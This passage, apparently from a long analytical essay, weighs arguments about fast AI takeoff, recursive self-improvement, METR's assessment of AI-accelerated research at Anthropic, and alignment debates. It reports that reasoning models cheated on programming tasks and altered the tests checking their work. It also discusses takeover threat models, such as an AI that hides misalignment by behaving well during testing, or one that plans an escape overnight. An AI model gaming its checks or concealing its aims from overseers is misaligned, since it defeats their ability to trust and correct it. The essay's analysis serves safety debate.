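This fits Pope's explanation, but it also fits Kulveit's alternative, in which culture is a second kind of evolution that began when ideas started to spread faster than they died out. To show how sudden this could be, Kulveit imagines a world where repeating a particular sequence of exactly 128 bits works as a magic spell that gives the speaker a big advantage. Apes that could copy more than well enough might go millions of years without the sequence, then leap ahead as soon as one of them happened to produce it.

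Pope does not explain why only humans crossed the threshold. He says he wasn't trying to, and that the stock of wasted learning may have been necessary for the leap but not sufficient. This defence is reasonable, because if the human leap needed such a stock, a similar leap in AI would need one too. But Kulveit's objection weakens the stronger claim that the cause of the human leap is well understood. Without knowing what triggered the leap, nobody can be sure that AI has no similar threshold.

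### No evidence or weak evidence?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, argues that Pope's conclusion wouldn't follow even if his biology were right. Historical comparisons hardly ever involve exactly the same mechanism, so forecasters who applied Pope's standard would have to discard most of them. Mowshowitz also imagines a past in which civilisation developed by small steps over millions of years, which people would surely have taken as a sign that intelligence grows gradually. If that history would have made a jump in AI seem less likely, our actual history must make one seem at least slightly more likely. This follows from the rules of probability, because a person's estimate before learning which history happened has to be the average of the estimates they might hold afterwards, weighted by how likely each history is.

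Pope answers that the human leap was practically certain whether or not intelligence has a general tendency to leap, because there was a billionfold waste to exploit. The Bayes factor is then 1, so the leap is no evidence for or against such a tendency. Soares's use of evolution assumes that the leap would have been almost impossible without a general tendency. The table shows how the evidence changes between these extremes, for someone who starts with even odds and assumes that a general tendency would have made the human leap certain.

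| Chance of the human leap without a general tendency | Bayes factor | Probability of a general tendency |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 50% |
| 80% | 1.25 | 56% |
| 50% | 2 | 67% |
| 10% | 10 | 91% |

Pope's reasoning is valid, but the analogy is worthless only in the top row, which requires near certainty about events that left little evidence. The bottom row is also hard to defend, since Christiano and Pope have each given a plausible specific cause. A probability between 80% and 50% seems reasonable, which gives a Bayes factor between 1.25 and 2. The effect on the probability of a jump in AI should be even smaller, because a tendency in evolution might not extend to products that companies improve and sell every few months.

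Pope also points out that most pairs of facts have no bearing on each other, such as the pattern of dust on his pillow and the state of North Korea's nuclear programme. But brains and neural networks have far more in common than that, since both are learning systems that acquire broad abilities. Pope accepts that they share some causes but thinks these support only obvious conclusions, such as that more computing effort brings faster progress. The analogy is therefore still some evidence for a jump, though weak. Setting it aside would remove a reason to expect a jump without adding any reason to expect smooth progress.

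### Farming and the question of timescale

A commenter on Pope's essay, yefreitor, objected that humans seem to have leapt twice, first when they pulled far ahead of other early human species and again when farming societies pulled far ahead of other human groups. Pope's mechanism accounts for the first leap, but people had been passing on knowledge for tens of thousands of years before they farmed. Yefreitor suspects that the second leap had more to do with general features of human intelligence, and that similar events in AI are therefore worth worrying about.

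Pope's account can probably be extended to cover farming. Farmers lived in larger and denser groups, so a good idea could reach more people, and some of their descendants invented writing, which reduced how much knowledge each generation lost. In the made-up example, either change would make the stock of techniques grow faster. So knowledge can start to accumulate faster more than once, without any change in the brain. Pope describes the waste that humans exploited as a one-time inefficiency, but farming is some evidence that removing one bottleneck can leave another.

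The history of farming also counts against Yudkowsky's version of the argument. People had roughly modern brains 100,000 years ago but began farming only about 10,000 years ago. If a small change in the brain directly gave humans mastery of many fields, most of the results took a very long time to appear. Humans needed that brain to make the leap, but they made it by accumulating knowledge over thousands of generations.

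The analogy also can't be used to estimate how long a leap in AI would take. The 10,000 years since farming began are about one six-hundredth of the time since humans and chimpanzees diverged. The same fraction of the 14 years since deep learning's breakthrough in 2012 is about nine days. But 10,000 years is also about 500 human generations, and if developers produced one generation of models a year, 500 generations would take five centuries. Nothing in the biology shows which conversion is right, so the human leap's suddenness compared with evolution isn't evidence for an AI takeoff of days or months.

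### Byrnes's alternative analogy

In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes (2025) agrees with Pope that evolution is too different from AI training to support detailed predictions. He prefers to compare AI training with the learning one brain does in a lifetime. In this comparison, the genome corresponds to the code AI developers write, and an adult human to a trained model.

To show why he still expects a leap, Byrnes imagines a demigod called Ev who designed human beings 100,000 years ago and then left them alone. When she comes back in 2025, they have the same brains, and no outside intelligence has given them new training data. Yet they have invented science, nuclear weapons and video games. Language models, by contrast, have improved because people kept giving them more parameters, more data and better training.

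Byrnes divides human progress into three parts: generating ideas, selecting the good ones, and building further ideas on those without any fixed limit. He thinks that Pope concentrates on the first, especially on how much information people can pass to one another, and that language models already do well at it. The second and third are harder. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics. They would need no new data, and no computer to check their proofs, because they can judge whether an idea makes sense, and this judgement improves with practice.

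AI can learn in a similar way where it has a reliable external check. A chess program can tell who won, and software can verify a formal proof. Law, military strategy and running a business have no such check. An AI with good judgement in every field could keep learning far beyond existing human knowledge. Byrnes calls the arrival of this ability the "sharp left turn". Pope thinks the speed of gathering new data would limit an AI, since theories in a new field need experiments. Byrnes replies that anyone with good judgement chooses better experiments and learns more from them, and that many answers are already in published papers but have gone unnoticed.

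This argument is stronger than the one from evolution because it identifies a specific ability that humans have and AI may lack. It also explains why the smooth record of language models could be a poor guide, since that record mostly measures what developers have put into the models. But the argument doesn't require a discrete jump. Byrnes guesses that the transition would be more gradual than a single training run and might take a couple of years, which would be a short takeoff but slow enough for people to watch it happen.

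Part of his evidence is also out of date. When Byrnes wrote, AI had not independently proved any long-standing mathematical conjecture, and it has since proved several. AI can now generate and select important new ideas in at least one field, mathematics, though software can check many of the results there. There is less evidence that current systems can do Byrnes's third part, which is to build on their own discoveries without limit. In early 2025 he saw this happening only within the limited text that a model can consider at once, or when developers trained the model again.

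### Would AI with a lasting memory repeat the human leap?

Kulveit suggests testing how inefficiently AI learns by explaining something new to a chatbot, then opening a new conversation and asking about it. In 2023, GPT-4 would have retained none of it. The conversation resembles an animal's life in Pope's account, since the model loses what it learned when the conversation ends. Pope argued that training wastes little, but he did not count what models learn while people are using them. *Continual learning*, in which a model keeps learning from experience after its initial training, could preserve what is lost between conversations.

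To estimate roughly how much lasting memory could recover, suppose a popular model has a billion conversations a day of 2,000 tokens each. That is 2 trillion tokens a day, more than Chinchilla's entire training text, and about 500 times that text in a year. This overhang is substantial, though nowhere near a billionfold. If developers preserved one part in 10,000, the share Pope assumed for human culture, they would gain 73 billion tokens a year, or about 5% of what Chinchilla trained on. Judged by volume, lasting memory would not cause a leap, especially since most conversations go over things the model already knows.

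Volume may be the wrong measure, though. An AI that spends a week finding out why a company's software keeps failing learns something that no public text contains. It could also copy the lesson exactly to every other instance of itself almost at once, while humans take 20 years to raise each new generation. In the earlier example, a stock of knowledge that grew by 3% a generation became 19 times as large after 100 generations. That takes humans 2,000 years, but an AI that updated itself daily would need 100 days. This is the most serious form of the argument from the human leap. It requires AI systems to learn faster than they forget and each discovery to make further discoveries easier, and nobody knows whether both would hold across many fields.

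When developers train a network on new material, it often loses older abilities. This problem, known as *catastrophic forgetting*, is a real obstacle. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* features Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed, who founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. Sutton thinks language models represent only about a quarter of intelligence, and he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". That second claim is a forecast about what his own methods will achieve, and he has a company to promote. *The sleep framework*, from Google Research, presents another method for helping language models retain knowledge as they continue to learn.

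Because of this work, continual learning is unlikely to be the kind of oversight that Ngo worried about. Evolution did not select apes for their ability to accumulate culture, but AI researchers know that their models lack lasting memory and are trying to provide it. They already have partial substitutes, such as letting models save notes for later sessions and training new models on the successful work of older ones. Each such improvement captures some of the learning that is now wasted and leaves less for a better method to gain, so the most likely result is a series of gains instead of one leap.

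A series of gains could still cross the point where learning begins to compound. In the made-up example, the culture that loses 10% of its knowledge each generation has about a tenth less after five generations, while the one that loses 5% has about a sixth more. That difference would be hard to notice among early humans, for whom five generations took a century. With an AI that updated itself daily, a developer measuring the right thing could see the difference within a week, and would then have about three months before the stock of knowledge had grown nineteenfold.

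## Could AI that does AI research produce the jump anyway?

Deep learning's smooth record comes from research done by humans. People chose the experiments, wrote the code and found the mistakes, and their numbers grew only as fast as companies could hire. Fast-takeoff proponents can accept that whole record and still argue that it doesn't show how progress will go once AI systems do the research. Each improvement in AI would then produce better researchers, who could make further improvements. This process, called *recursive self-improvement*, could produce a jump that the earlier curves gave no sign of.

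Pope, who rejects the argument from evolution, accepts that a fast takeoff could happen in two ways. AI systems could contribute to research on AI capabilities, creating a feedback loop with "a sharp upwards kink" around the time their contributions overtook those of humans. They could also gather their own training data. For example, an AI could learn bioengineering much faster than human scientists do by rapidly alternating between biological experiments and analysis.

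Pope expects both processes to be less abrupt than the human leap, because neither would suddenly draw on anything like the learning that culture preserved. He also expects the gains to be less general, since an AI would need new training data for each new field. Developers could study both in advance, because early forms already exist.

A kink in a trend can also be smooth on a shorter timescale. Suppose AI does 1% as much useful research as humans do, and its contribution doubles every six months. After a little over three years, it matches the human contribution, and research as a whole runs at twice its old speed. Two years later, research runs at 17 times its old speed.

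Mowshowitz suggests that the acceleration could amount to orders of magnitude, because an AI that matched a human researcher could work at machine speed in a great many copies. Even if AI took over research one role at a time, he expects vast superintelligence within a few years at most. He considers that sharp enough, given that the industrial age lasted centuries and the information age decades. His argument supports a short takeoff, which Pope does not rule out, but it doesn't require a break in the trend.

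### Would AI be unusually good at AI research?

Early writing on FOOM gave self-improvement a central role. In 2022 Soares wrote that its important lesson had always been that a sufficiently smart AI would rapidly improve until it left humans far behind, not that the first dangerous AI would be a small program rewriting itself. He acknowledged that his thinking had changed in one big way, and that people might "fumble their way" to an AI with drastic abilities before it did much self-improvement. He also told Christiano that his expectation of a jump didn't depend on self-improvement.

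Christiano asked why AI should be so much better at AI research than at other work. Yudkowsky had once argued that AI would have a great advantage in programming because humans have no part of the brain specialised for it. But the AI systems learning to code in 2022 used much the same styles and tools as people, and their coding was improving alongside their other skills. If that continues, AI will already be changing many other jobs by the time it takes over AI research, and it will speed up research slightly before it speeds it up radically. Christiano concluded that the pace of AI progress under human researchers is a reasonable guide to the speed of takeoff, which contradicts the reply about the wrong workforce.

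One commenter objected that abilities can emerge abruptly, and that the first model able to write a worthwhile paper combining two fields might come up with five good ideas instead of half of one. Christiano still expected AI to speed up such work a little before it sped it up a lot.

Events since then have mostly followed Christiano's order, although AI has become better at programming than at many other skills. AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies and does a growing share of their research, while Claude Fable 5.2 still fails more than half of paid freelance projects. Companies have had an especially strong reason to train AI for the work that produces better AI, and programs can check much of that work.

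### When does feedback speed up progress?

Self-improvement doesn't automatically accelerate. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each new gain takes more work than the last. Suppose that every gain in capability makes research *s* times as fast, and that the next gain takes *c* times as much work. The time needed for each gain, *T*, then changes by a constant factor:

$$\frac{T_{\text{next}}}{T_{\text{last}}} = \frac{c}{s}$$

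Progress speeds up only if *s* is greater than *c*. In the table, the first gain is assumed to take 12 months, and each later one to take 1.5 times as much work as the one before.

| Research speed-up from each gain (*s*) | First gain | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2× | 12 months | 15 months | 19 months | 23 months |
| 1.8× | 12 months | 10 months | 8 months | 7 months |
| 3× | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months | 6 weeks |
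| 15× | 12 months | 5 weeks | 4 days | 9 hours |

Only the last row looks like FOOM. At 1.8× the condition holds from the start, but the first four gains still take about three years, which leaves plenty of time to see the pace rising. This is close to what Christiano expects: feedback passes the threshold well before takeoff, while progress is still slow compared with human abilities, so crossing it isn't dramatic. A sudden jump would require *s* to be far above *c*, or to rise abruptly.

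### What could hold the research back?

Skeptics give several reasons why *s* may stay low even if AI becomes an excellent researcher. Ideas have to be tested, and testing takes computing power, which AI can't copy the way it copies itself. Large training runs take time. Data from biology or business arrive only as fast as cells grow and customers respond, which limits Pope's second route in particular.

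Cotra (2026), who works at METR, expects fast progress, but in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* she estimates how much these limits reduce the effect of a research speed-up. AI capability grows through both better software and more training compute. If software normally supplies between half and two-thirds of that growth, and compute keeps growing at its usual rate, software progress has to run 2.5 to 3 times as fast as usual for overall progress to double.

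Better software in turn needs both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of software progress is proportional to the square root of the product of labour and experiment compute. Doubling or tripling that rate with no extra compute therefore takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra estimates that the speed-up would currently take about 10 times as much labour. She compares this to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside. Before AI helped much, hiring and growing compute offset the rising difficulty of new ideas and kept the pace steady.

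Work that AI doesn't speed up can impose a stricter limit. A discussion of a post by Thomas Kwa, who also works at METR, gives the example of researchers who spend half their time on work other than coding. If all of that work is essential and none of it can go faster, even instant coding would at most double their output. To raise output further, AI would also have to get better at choosing experiments and interpreting results.

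The compute limit is a severe obstacle to FOOM. Fitting 20 years of software progress into eight weeks means going 130 times as fast. That takes about 17,000 times as much research labour under Cotra's square-root rule, with experiment compute fixed, even if new ideas get no harder to find. This isn't impossible, because AI labour can grow enormously through copying, but the copies need chips too. Nobody has tested the rule near such extremes, and capable AI researchers might find ways to learn more from smaller experiments.

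### What METR found at Anthropic

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

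The estimate is uncertain. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure: Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

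Outsiders also can't check the most important evidence. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the ground that publishing it could help competitors. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too. He adds that the public models alone could support a different reading, in which Anthropic's Mythos was a single step up and the pace otherwise stayed the same. The scores of unreleased models make this reading hard to maintain.

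We can't tell from one year of faster progress whether each gain is now making the next one come sooner. Reasoning models also roughly doubled the pace of progress when they arrived, without requiring self-improvement. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a larger part when Anthropic's acceleration began in late 2025, which fits nostalgebraist's suggestion that reasoning training was responsible. AI assistance may have kept the pace high since.

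Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes how much credit AI deserves. He argues that once AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments. He uses a formula from Greenblatt:

$$\text{software progress} \propto \text{labour}^{0.55} \times \text{compute}^{0.45}$$

After allowing for the extra experiment compute, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI. Anthropic has been buying computing power quickly. Josh You of Epoch AI, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. In Greenblatt's formula, four times the experiment compute makes software progress almost 1.9 times as fast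 with no extra labour. But Anthropic's total spending pays for serving customers as well as for experiments, and part of any increase only makes up for ideas getting harder to find. If Tadepalli is right, the feedback loop depends heavily on how fast a company can obtain chips, which makes a takeoff within weeks less plausible.

Anthropic's own staff report a larger effect. They put the speed-up from internal models at about 12 times, close to Cotra's estimate of the speed-up now needed to double overall progress. Both numbers are rough, so their agreement is weak evidence. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticises an earlier staff survey because Anthropic had not explained what it asked or how long people spent answering. Better measurements may follow, since Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside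 frontier labs* proposes regular figures on how much AI research is done by AI. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure.

Companies already treat this kind of acceleration as a warning sign. Before its stock-market listing, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the company's models of July 2026 had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold, but agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from them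 was low.

### Forecasts for 2027

METR's findings led the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, to sharply shorten its timelines. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI had sped up progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times its historical rate, five months ahead of the scenario. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had reported only slightly shorter timelines. At that time, even the most aggressive version of the group's model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November.

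The forecasts centre on a *superhuman AI researcher*. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human researchers in the world without AI. Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when it will arrive:

| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
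| Extend the speed-up that staff report, assuming exponential growth | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far AI has automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up per point on Epoch's index | July or December 2027 |
| Use the group's full model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7× speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The full model gives a later date if the AI-driven speed-up was only 1.2× in May 2026, because that implies slower growth than in most of its simulations with a 1.7× speed-up in November. Taking everything into account, all the forecasters think a superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

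The forecast for the first step mostly extends recent trends, without assuming that automation speeds them up further, so a superhuman AI researcher could arrive in late 2027 on a fairly smooth curve. Feedback matters more in the next step, where the forecasters see a substantial chance that AI will go within months from matching the best AI researchers to surpassing experts in nearly every field. That would be a very short takeoff, and perhaps also a capability jump.

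The methods are only partly independent, because most rely on Anthropic data from a short period. If Tadepalli is right that AI explains less than half of the acceleration, then even METR's central estimate of 1.9 times for growth in Anthropic's benchmark scores implies an AI-driven speed-up below about 1.45 times. The model's poor forecast in August is another reason for caution. Its authors are still working out what went wrong, and simulations that match one surprising number may still explain it wrongly.

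The surprise is still evidence against the view that AI's contribution would grow slowly. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. A modest speed-up seems to have come before a larger one, as Christiano predicted, but the speed-up grew faster than many careful forecasters thought likely.

### Research that nobody can score automatically

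In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and think people should take recursive self-improvement seriously, but they doubt that most tests measure progress towards it. Those tests mainly use tasks where success is easy to verify, and Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on those tasks and on open-ended ones. When their project asked leading AI agents to do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers.

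METR's estimate concerns well-defined tasks, so it is compatible with this result. How much AI could speed up AI research depends on how much of that research is open-ended. Much of it has a measurable goal, such as reaching the same loss with less compute, and AI could speed that up without being able to write an original paper. Work on a new paradigm of the kind Byrnes expects would be much harder to score, and people might remain the bottleneck there. In that case AI would accelerate the many small improvements that have driven much of deep learning's progress, while large insights would still come at a human pace. The agents in the test were older than Claude Fable 5.2, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test as models improve.

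Kapoor and colleagues also argue that how fast people and organisations change will limit AI's effects on society more than AI's capabilities will. They want to reform slow processes such as clinical trials so that people benefit sooner from AI's discoveries. But slow institutions wouldn't stop an AI company from improving its own models inside its data centres.

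## If capabilities grow gradually, can alignment still fail suddenly?

Faster AI research would be much less dangerous if the resulting systems kept doing what their developers intended. Soares's sharp left turn therefore requires both that capabilities generalise far and that alignment fails to generalise with them. Smooth scaling curves are not direct evidence about alignment, because loss and benchmark scores measure what a model can do rather than what it will try to do. Skeptics therefore need other arguments. Pope argues that alignment techniques mostly keep working as AI improves. Others argue that gradual progress lets developers find and correct failures while AI systems are still too weak to cause a catastrophe.

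Pope also rejects Soares's precedent, in which humans evolved to reproduce and then invented condoms. A brain learns throughout life, so Pope regards a modern person as a new training run on different data rather than an ancient human who began to behave differently in a new setting. If he is right, the precedent doesn't show whether a trained system's goals will still match its training objective when its circumstances change.

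### Pope's pairing test

In 2023 Pope listed eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in capability, which make 88 pairs. The techniques include *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. The advances include Chinchilla's balance between model size and amount of training text, number formats that need less computation, and RETRO, a design that lets a model look up passages in a database. For each pair, researchers can ask whether adopting the advance makes the technique work less well.

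Pope expects some smaller problems but no catastrophic interference between any pair. Switching to RETRO, for example, would disrupt the settings developers had chosen for RLHF and give them another component to track. He thinks ordinary engineering could fix such problems, especially since the people behind these advances weren't trying to keep older alignment techniques working. His main exception is interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, because a new design may work quite differently inside.

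Pope predicted this but did not run the 88 experiments, though he urged researchers to start measuring. Even if all 88 succeeded, that would not rule out rare failures. If 3% of such pairs interfered badly, 88 independent trials would still all succeed about 7% of the time.

A bigger limitation is that most of the eleven advances make training cheaper or more stable without giving a model a new kind of ability. Mowshowitz replied to Pope that a technique's success at one level of capability does not show that it will succeed at a much higher one. RLHF may work equally well with any number format but still weaken once a model's answers become too hard for people to judge, and pairing it with a new format would not reveal that.

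Reasoning training came later and was a harder test. Reasoning models still followed instructions, but some cheated. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on programming tasks, and some models altered the tests meant to check their work. Newer models cheat less often. That fits Pope's expectation of trouble that engineers can reduce, but the cheating was also fairly easy to notice.

Pope is more worried about AI systems that repeatedly refine their own training data. A model gets its values mostly from its data, so new data can change them in a way that a more efficient training method would not. He still considers the risk manageable, because training a model to act a certain way in one situation mainly makes it act that way in similar situations. He is less sure what happens over many generations when each model learns from the previous one's output.

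### Does the case for doom need FOOM?

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, and they call for a worldwide halt to its development. They see the central difficulty as the gap between "before", when an AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist correction, and "after", when it would succeed if it tried. Engineers can test their ideas only before the gap, but those ideas have to work on the first try after it.

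In *More Was Possible*, a review for Asterisk magazine, Collier objected that this argument needs a fast takeoff, which the book barely defends. She thinks developers will have more than one attempt if progress is continuous, even if it is fairly quick. She notes that Yudkowsky once expected AI to spend almost no time between the levels of a village idiot and Einstein, but it has spent plenty of time there. Yudkowsky told her that his arguments don't depend on a fast takeoff.

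Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, defended Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). He considers FOOM, or rapid recursive self-improvement, plausible but unnecessary for the book's argument. Harms says Yudkowsky and Soares included a story about an AI called Sable, which can't improve itself much until after humans have lost control, to show that their argument doesn't rely on self-improvement. He compares superintelligence to an asteroid detected late. People already have spacecraft and relevant experience, but they get only one chance to deflect it, because a miss kills everyone. On this view, today's alignment research is relevant but insufficient. Mowshowitz (2025), in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, agreed that the book "very explicitly does not depend on the foom".

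Collier then conceded that she had overstated the point about FOOM. She still thinks the argument needs "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first dangerous AI and earlier ones. In the book's story, Sable's developers leave it to think for 16 hours overnight, and by morning it has a workable plan to escape their control, which no earlier AI had managed. One defender of the book answered that in any story, however gradual, some AI has to be the first with a workable plan. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, writes in *A Reply to MacAskill* (2025) that the overnight run was based on a real run in which OpenAI's o3 worked on abstract puzzles. He thinks the field regularly takes steps of that size.

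Both descriptions of Sable can be accurate. In the earlier example of a fifty-step task, a modest gain at each step took a model from almost certain failure to probable success, and the same could happen with an escape plan. Collier and her critics therefore disagree less about how smoothly capabilities grow than about whether lessons from one model will apply to the next.

They also disagree about how certain disaster is. Collier accepts that the chance is unacceptably high, but not that every current plan must fail. The philosopher William MacAskill similarly asks how anyone can be so confident that today's work, if it is merely insufficient, will stay insufficient when researchers have more time and help from AI at about human level. Bensinger, partly paraphrasing a colleague, answers that such AI would contribute basically nothing. He thinks aligning a superintelligence takes a deep understanding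 of how intelligence works, and that people working with weak AI would only produce shallow fixes.

The danger doesn't require FOOM, but anyone who argues that failure is nearly certain has to explain why developers can't learn enough during a gradual takeoff. FOOM would be one explanation, because it would leave them no time to learn. Without it, the argument for near-certain failure depends on Bensinger's claim about shallow fixes, which is much harder to establish.

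### Will there be one critical try?

A commenter on Harms's post questioned whether there would be any single system that developers had to get right. Without FOOM, he argued, AI systems would gradually take over more of the world's decisions through many releases, and developers could correct each release's faults in the next.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, develop the same argument. If people genetically engineered their children to be smarter over many generations, the enhanced humans could eventually defeat everyone else. But people would have more than one chance to make genetic engineering safe, because they would see problems in the earlier generations. Barnett and colleagues also point to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which could not conquer the world either. They expect AI to spend a long time in that middle range.

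Barnett and colleagues point to evidence that language models became much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5, as OpenAI released them, saw what went wrong and fixed it. They run Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI, so they have a commercial interest in development continuing. Their evidence therefore needs careful checking, but the improvement in control is real. However, the evidence comes entirely from models too weak to take over, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect alignment to look successful in such models.

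Defenders of the book reply that even if each step is small, some system will be the first that could win if it were misaligned. Bensinger imagines a ruler who feels safe from a coup because he gives his general only one new soldier a day. The army grows gradually, but the general's good behaviour while he is weak is weak evidence of what he will do once a coup would succeed.

How strongly a clean test record supports alignment depends on whether a misaligned AI would reveal itself before it could take over. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 independent tests on an AI that is not yet capable of a takeover. If a misaligned AI had a 1% chance of giving itself away in each test, it would have only a 0.004% chance of passing them all, so a clean record would be very strong evidence of alignment. If it behaved well whenever it expected to lose, it would pass every test, just as an aligned AI would,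 and the record would be no evidence either way (a Bayes factor of 1). Gradual progress therefore helps a great deal if misaligned systems go through a clumsy stage in which they reveal their aims. AI models' cheating on programming tasks is some evidence of such a stage, although a model that cuts corners on a task isn't necessarily seeking power.

The level of intelligence an AI would need to take over the world also isn't fixed, Collier argues, because the outcome depends on how people and other AI systems respond. Some of the work, such as developing new biological agents, may also require slow experiments that intelligence can't replace. In a gradual takeoff, defenders would have strong AI of their own, so an attacker would need to be even stronger. With FOOM, one system would face a world that had no time to prepare.

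This protection weakens if the defenders' AI systems share the attacker's flaws, which is plausible when companies train their models in similar ways. The book describes a scenario in which thousands of superhuman systems all wait until a change of strategy would benefit them. Gradual progress also means that many systems, rather than one, would become capable enough to be dangerous. If each of fifty systems had an independent 99% chance of being safe, the chance that all of them were safe would be only about 61%. This would matter less if the safe systems could contain the others.

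Another commenter worried that people could lose control well before any AI tried to take it. As businesses and governments come to depend on AI, shutting it down becomes harder, and there may be no single event that shows they have waited too long. Barnett and colleagues' comparison with Microsoft supports this worry as well as their own argument, because a system that is hard to shut down is also hard to correct.

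### How good does alignment have to be?

Having to succeed on the first try is less frightening if success is easy. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who was about to join Anthropic when he reviewed the book's argument, agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that today's methods probably give AI systems somewhat strange motives. But he thinks their argument focuses too much on AI systems that pursue their own long-term goals as hard as they can. For such a system, even slightly wrong goals could be disastrous.

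Carlsmith would rather build AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power when it has the chance. Its motives would not have to match human ones exactly. He compares it to image-recognition software, which makes some mistakes no person would make but can still be reliable enough to use. Refusing certain actions leaves more room for error than planning the whole future, because the refusal only has to hold in the dangerous situations the AI actually meets.

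He also thinks people who worry about alignment often treat a chatbot's strange outburst as a sign that alignment is hard, but don't treat the rarity of such outbursts as a sign that it is easy. Well-behaved models count in favour of Pope's view, at least for AI not much stronger than today's. Carlsmith hopes developers can use such AI to do a lot of alignment research before they build anything far more capable.

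However, an AI with some long-term aims might find a harmful option that its refusals don't cover. Carlsmith also accepts that developers must get good behaviour to carry over on the first try that matters for safety, and that strange motives make it harder to predict whether it will. He calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on smarter-than-human systems with such motives to refuse power.

### Are small steps between models enough?

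In 2022 Yudkowsky published a list of 43 reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI. A critic who reassessed the list in 2026 thinks its warnings about sudden changes depend heavily on vague words such as "powerful". He argues that developers only have to align each model well enough to move to the next, from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 and then to GPT-5.5, improving their methods as they go. The methods that aligned GPT-3 therefore don't need to work on GPT-5.4. AI companies describe their safety plans in much the same way. The critic adds that AI was already helping heavily with AI research in early 2026, without the sharp gain in capability that Yudkowsky feared.

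One commenter replied that danger need not grow at the same rate as capability. Suppose an AI starts 50 units below the level at which it could do catastrophic harm and gains one unit a month. For 50 months, every release is safe and the safety reports are reassuring. The next few releases are dangerous, even though each gains no more than the earlier ones did, so a developer who judged risk by the size of the gain would see nothing unusual.

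Small steps therefore help most if developers can measure how far away the danger is. They can partly do this for some abilities, such as hacking, but measuring an AI's aims is harder. Another commenter pointed out that Anthropic expressed less confidence in its models' alignment in its 2026 reports than in earlier ones. The company's tests for hidden misalignment rely partly on models lacking the skill to conceal it, and that assumption is becoming less safe as models improve.

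Unnoticed faults can also add up. If each new model kept 98% of some intended behaviour from the one before, only about 55% would remain after thirty models, although no single step looked alarming. A developer could catch this early by comparing each model with the original intention, and not just with its predecessor. But correction takes time, and if AI research runs twice as fast, the same small step in capability takes half as long, so developers have half the time to fix faults before the next model arrives.

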